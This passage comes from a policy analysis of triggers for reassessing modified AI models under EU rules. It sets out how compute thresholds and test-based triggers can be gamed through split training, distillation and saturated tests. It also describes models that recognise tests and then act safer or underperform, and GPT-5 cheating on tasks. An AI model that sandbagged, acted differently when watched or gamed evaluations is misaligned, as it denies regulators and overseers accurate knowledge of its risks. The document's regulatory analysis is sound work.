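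Only ALLaM, probably the least dangerous change in the table, triggers the one-third rule. The table shows that the rule misses some risky changes, but not what proportion it misses, because researchers chose most of these cases to demonstrate that small changes can do harm.

### What the compute rule is meant to do

Defenders of the one-third rule could reply that this test is unfair, because the rule decides when a company takes on a provider's duties and nobody designed it to detect every hazard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues, drawing on Davidson and colleagues, note that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A threshold low enough to cover fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would also cover practically everyone who fine-tunes a model, including students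 and hobbyists.

A full reassessment would also be the wrong response to some of these cases. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals to commit a crime will not submit a safety report to the authorities. Criminal law may deter that person, and the original developer can make the refusals harder to remove. OpenAI controlled the service that Qi and colleagues used, so it could screen customers' data and test the resulting models. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will need to place such duties on original developers. They also suggest voluntary guidance and clearer rules on when a modifier must pay for harm.

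This reply is strong for deliberate misuse through a company's own service. It is weaker for a medical company that downloads a model, fine-tunes it in good faith and unknowingly makes it less safe. The original developer can't monitor the downloaded copy, and the medical company would probably follow a rule if there were one. The company needs to know that it should test refusals again, but the one-third rule gives it no reason to. It wouldn't need to repeat the whole assessment.

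The reply doesn't cover GPT-4o or R1 either, because their developers already had full responsibility for them. Anyone who reused the threshold to decide when providers should reassess their own updates would miss both.

### Data that would settle the question

A random sample of real modifications would be more useful than further demonstrations. Researchers could choose several hundred fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, estimate how much compute each modification used relative to training the original model, and test each modified model alongside the original. The tests would need to cover dangerous abilities, refusals, and answers to ordinary questions.

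Some of the necessary information is already public. Choi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 models from the less downloaded part of a pool of 5,000 popular fine-tuned models. Of these, 65% came with training settings and 73% with evaluation results. But researchers would also need the size of each training dataset, and would have to run most of the safety tests themselves.

Suppose researchers tested 300 modified models, each changed using less than 1% of the original training compute, and found that none had become seriously less safe. They could then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such modifications make a model seriously less safe, because if the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no cases only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). That would be good evidence for not retesting models after small fine-tunes. If 30 of the 300 had become seriously less safe, the case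 for a quick refusal test after every fine-tune would be very strong.

A random sample would contain few modifications above the one-third threshold, so researchers would have to study large changes separately. They could train copies of one model on Arabic, code and biology, testing each copy after 1%, 10%, 33% and 50% of the compute used to train the original. If danger rose at about the same rate for all three, a compute threshold would be a reasonable proxy for risk. If the biology copy became dangerous after 1% and the Arabic copy never did, regulators would do better to base the trigger on the subject of the training data.

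None of these tests would show how often modified models hurt people. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI system without asking whether anyone had modified the model. Incident reports could fill part of this gap if they recorded which version of a model was involved, who had modified it, and how.

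## Which triggers can be gamed

In most of the cases so far, nobody was trying to avoid a trigger. But a full reassessment can take months and delay a release, so some developers will want to avoid it. A developer games a trigger by arranging a change so that it falls outside the rule without being any safer.

The evidence of gaming is stronger for some triggers than for others. Companies' own decisions about which models need a safety report have caused several well-documented disputes. Researchers have identified ways around a compute threshold, but these are mostly hypothetical, and few modifiers come close enough to the one-third threshold to need them.

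### Staying below a compute threshold

The simplest method is to stop training just below the threshold. A modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could train it on 4.9 trillion more tokens instead of just over 5 trillion. The model would be almost as capable, and the modifier would have no new duties.

Two companies could also stay under the threshold by dividing the training between them. If each adds 20% of the original compute, the final model has had 40% more training than the original, but neither company has crossed the threshold. The European Commission compares "the modification" with "the original model". It does not say that successive modifications add up, or whether the second company's original model is the first version or the one it downloaded. If the downloaded version counts as the original, the limit rises with each modification. Three companies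 that each added 33% of all the compute used so far would then stay under the threshold while more than doubling the total (1.33^3 ≈ 2.35).

A company probably couldn't avoid the trigger by hiring a contractor for half the work, because the Commission treats a company that has a model developed on its behalf as the provider. Unrelated companies are harder to deal with, since they may split the work without meaning to avoid the trigger.

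For a model without systemic risk, a modifier can also shift work into activities that the narrower count leaves out. In the earlier example of a developer that generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, only six of every 26 operations counted. If the original developer generated no such data, a modifier who worked this way could report just under a third of the original compute while using about 1.4 times the original in total. The harm is limited, because a modifier who crosses the threshold for such a model takes on only documentation and copyright duties.

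The Commission allows a 30% error margin in compute estimates, so a modifier could calculate a share below a third when the true share is as high as 62%. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, so an estimate has to reflect the developer's best judgement, and providers should document their method and assumptions. But a modifier who calculates a share below a third does not become a provider, and may never have to show anyone the calculation.

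### Distillation from an uncounted parent

Distillation leaves a larger gap, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent model. Suppose a modifier uses a trillion-parameter parent to write 10 billion tokens of explanations, then trains the 70-billion-parameter model on them. Under the narrower count, which applies to this model, the modification takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original compute. The wider count would add the compute used to write the explanations, raising the share to about 0.4%, but would exclude that compute if the modifier published the explanations. Neither count includes the compute used to train the parent, which might have been 10^26 FLOP.

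In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model in ways like this can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to 90%, though one comparison they present shows a saving of 60%. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

In one scenario, a developer trains a very large "incognito" parent model, never releases it, and sells only the smaller model distilled from it. This might not get around the EU's rules, because the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. But the Commission does not say whether producing training data for another model counts as such a process.

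The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer's duties then start when the Commission informs it. If a model passes 10^25 FLOP and the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the developer has those duties from the moment the model passed the threshold and may face a fine. Staying below the threshold can therefore delay a developer's duties even if the Commission eventually designates the model.

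### Proposed repairs to the compute count

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote partly about a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but their repairs could apply elsewhere. They would add fine-tuning to a model's total training compute once it exceeds 15% of the original, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They base the 15% on a scaling law in which a model's test loss (a measure of its prediction errors) falls as compute rises:

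loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

The target is a 2% fall in the loss, which is large enough to be confidently distinguished from random variation of about 1%. Achieving it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which is rounded up. By the same formula, increasing compute by one-third reduces the loss by about 4%, and two modifications that each increase compute by 20% together reduce it by about 5%.

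The 15% figure is therefore based on measurement, unlike the Commission's one-third. But the formula describes general ability after more training on broad data, so the rule would still miss a short fine-tune that removes refusals. Counting successive modifications together would do more to prevent gaming than lowering the threshold, because a modifier can stay just under 15% as easily as just under one-third.

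They propose other repairs for techniques that save training compute:

| Technique | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Distillation and similar reuse | Cover the new model whenever its parent is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold (to 10^24 FLOP in the EU) |
| Model expansion, which adds untrained parameters to a trained model | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
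| Much more computation while answering | Convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute |

Under the last fix, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used a thousand times the usual inference compute would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many developers would rely on extra inference compute just to avoid a rule, because it makes every answer more expensive.

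Covering every model with a large parent would close the distillation gap, but it could also cover a small tutoring model that learned from a commercial chatbot. The researchers expected this to add little work for regulators, because fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP when they wrote the paper. But they note that distillation is cheap enough for the number to grow quickly. A team of six made Orca, one of their examples.

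### Choosing tests that show little change

A developer can avoid a trigger based on test results by deliberately choosing a test on which the earlier version already scores near the top, or by continuing to use one that was informative a year ago but no longer is. If the earlier version scored 96%, the largest possible gain is four points, so a trigger that requires a ten-point gain can never apply. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models already score near the top. This shows how quickly tests stop being informative, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic chose them to hide a change.

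A developer can also put less effort into drawing out the new version's abilities. Suppose the original model solves a hacking challenge on 5% of attempts. If testers give it 12 attempts, it has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. The modified model succeeds on 8% of attempts, but testers give it only four. Its chance of succeeding at least once is then 28%, so its score falls even though its success rate per attempt has risen by more than half. Testers can also reduce effort by accident, as when SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent briefly ran with much less computation.

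A developer can also avoid a trigger by repeating a noisy test and reporting the lowest result. Suppose the trigger is a gain of five points, the true gain is six, and each comparison has the error of about four points estimated earlier for Epoch AI's index. A single comparison would show a gain below five about 35% of the time. With three independent comparisons, the developer would get at least one gain below five about 72% of the time. A rule can prevent this by fixing the questions, the number of attempts and the number of runs before testing starts.

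### Models that recognise a test

Test results can mislead even when the developer is honest. A model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario, and then behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. It may also underperform, so that testers underestimate its abilities. In the limitations of its August 2026 report, Anthropic says that recognition of tests "may be more prevalent than we believe" and that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company thinks.

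A before-and-after comparison is especially vulnerable to gaming if the modification changes how well the model recognises tests. The model's refusal score could then rise while its behaviour in ordinary use gets worse.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes one way to look for underperformance. METR used AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. In the review, METR also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. This approach depends on reasoning that reviewers can follow and on accurate answers from the company. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved, and OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

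### Renaming or dividing a change

A trigger based on a list of change types depends on how developers describe their changes. If the list includes "new tools", a developer can call an email connection an "integration" or a "setting". If it includes training on dangerous biology, a developer can describe the dataset as general life science. Williams and colleagues doubt that regulators could always tell the two apart, even with an honest developer.

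A gradual rollout can divide a large change into small ones. A developer might let an agent read email in March, draft replies in May and send them without approval in July, and treat each step as minor. But developers also release features gradually as a precaution, so they can stop if something goes wrong. A regulator usually can't tell from the schedule whether a developer is being cautious or avoiding an assessment, but it can require an assessment of the widest planned access before the first step.

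A developer can also avoid a trigger by leaving users to connect tools themselves. If it provides a standard way to connect outside services and a user connects a bank account, the developer has not added a banking tool. OpenAI's Dots work partly like this, though nothing suggests that OpenAI designed them to avoid a rule, and users have good reasons to want the choice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* limits this tactic by requiring developers to consider integrations they can reasonably foresee.

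### The release of GPT-4.1

When a rule relies on judgement, the developer may not need to rearrange anything. It can decide that a change doesn't matter.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without the safety report, or system card, that usually accompanies its models. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. Asked about the missing report, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to an extract published by AllSides (2025). CyberScoop noted that OpenAI had published such reports for earlier fine-tuned models. It also reported that, in a test by the red-teaming company SplxAI, GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse.

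OpenAI decided what counted as a frontier model, and without a report outsiders had little basis for checking its decision. OpenAI may have been right that the model added little catastrophic risk, and one company's test doesn't settle that question. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

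OpenAI revised its safety framework the day after the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that the company had updated the framework, but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about a Financial Times report that the company had cut safety testing from months to days, a spokesperson replied that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not "very fair".

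### Anthropic's estimate of a factor of two

METR's reviews of Anthropic provide better evidence about judgement, because METR saw private information. The relevant threshold is for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which involves progress at double the earlier rate.

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used one of Anthropic's own indicators to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

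METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

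The gap between the two versions does not necessarily mean that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone. It wrote the caveat down and gave METR the document that contained it. METR's own later estimate was also about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). When a quantity is this uncertain, a company can truthfully describe it as below the threshold or around it, and the wording may determine whether anyone acts.

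Anthropic has also published findings that make it look worse. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had missed, and the company raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was at first sceptical of the reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose.

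A company that writes its own policy can also change the threshold. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to document a case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic replaced this threshold and a higher one with a single threshold at the higher level, and dropped the promise to make that case. Anthropic may have been right that the lower threshold had become too subjective for the company to rule out that a model had crossed it, but the change removed a trigger that its models were approaching. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

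### How Williams and colleagues rate the criteria

Williams and colleagues list 15 criteria that a regulator could use to decide which downstream developers to cover, and give the advantages and disadvantages of each. The table shows the criteria most relevant to modifications.

| Criterion | Main advantage | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the modification | Easy to measure | Somewhat gameable; misses cheap changes |
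| Compute used | Easy to measure; tends to cover developers with the most resources | Somewhat gameable; misses changes that use little compute |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Easy to measure; more precise than the type of change | Somewhat gameable; misses small harmful datasets |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Targets training more likely to raise some risks | Hard to classify; misses other kinds of change |
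| Type of modification | Easy to measure; sometimes a good proxy for risk | Developers may turn to techniques the rule doesn't cover |
| Improvement in capability | Good proxy for some risks | Requires testing, after the change |
| Increase in inference cost | Good proxy for some risks | Applies only to some changes |
| How the developer releases the model | May predict harmful use | Developers may choose other kinds of release |
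| Modifications the original developer permits | Easy to measure | May lead original developers to restrict too much |

The paper calls only cost, compute and the amount of data "somewhat gameable". A developer can stay just below a threshold set on any of the three. The paper doesn't apply the label to improvements in capability, though a developer that chooses its own tests and level of effort has at least as much room to influence that result. The ratings are also based on judgement, because few rules were in force to show how developers respond.

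### Cumulative counting and a fixed reference version

Adding up successive modifications would deal with the case of two companies that each contribute 20%, but it would also make the last modifier responsible for everyone else's work. If five companies each added 7%, the fifth would cross the one-third threshold and become the provider, though it did no more than the first. Each modifier would also need to know what the earlier ones did. EU food law requires businesses to record whom they bought from and whom they supplied, and Williams and colleagues suggest similar records for models. Keeping them would be cheap for one company, but Choi and colleagues found that many existing models lack the information.

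Comparing each new version with the last fully assessed one does the same for small gains in test results. The developer has to keep the old version, along with the tools and filters it had at the time, and run new tests on both versions. This roughly doubles the work of each light check. A company can do this with its own models, but outsiders may start from a version that nobody has fully assessed, or may be unable to obtain the assessed version.

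Neither remedy helps with a single change that is small and dangerous, and neither affects a developer that simply decides a change doesn't matter.

### Undisclosed tests and outside audit

If someone else keeps the test questions secret, a developer can't choose easy ones or train a model on the answers. However, an evaluator has to write new questions repeatedly. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question, so a test may be secret only the first time it is used. Running the model elsewhere means handing over its parameters, which are valuable and dangerous to lose. A developer also can't easily challenge a bad result on a test it hasn't seen. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising that a scenario is artificial.

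Outside auditors can examine the company's judgement as well as its scores, but what they find depends on their access. METR (2026) checked Claude Mythos 5.1, an incremental version, under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own, half the minimum that the Code suggests for most evaluations. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

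Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's investigation of faster research went much deeper, using internal data and staff interviews, and took several months. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public with METR's conclusions and without most of the evidence behind them. A regulator that could read the full version would partly solve this, if its staff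 could judge the evidence and keep it secure.

Audits on this scale are possible for a few leading models, but not for tens of thousands of fine-tuned ones. Anthropic argues that wider outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. The European Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first.

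### Requiring any one of several triggers

If any one of several triggers is enough to require a new assessment, a developer has to avoid all of them to avoid reassessment. Suppose three triggers each catch 60% of risky changes, and their misses are independent. Together they would miss only 6.4% (0.4^3).

False alarms would add up in the same way. If each trigger wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes, the three together flag about 14%. In the earlier example, with 980 harmless modifications and full assessments at 50 units each, unnecessary assessments would rise from 49 to about 140, adding roughly 4,500 units.

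The benefit would probably be smaller than this calculation implies, because the triggers tend to miss the same changes. A short fine-tune that weakens refusals uses little compute, barely changes the model's capability profile and adds no tool, so it would set off none of those three triggers. A developer that wanted to avoid a reassessment could look for such changes. Adding a refusal test would help more than adding another measure of size, because it could detect a change that the other triggers tend to miss.
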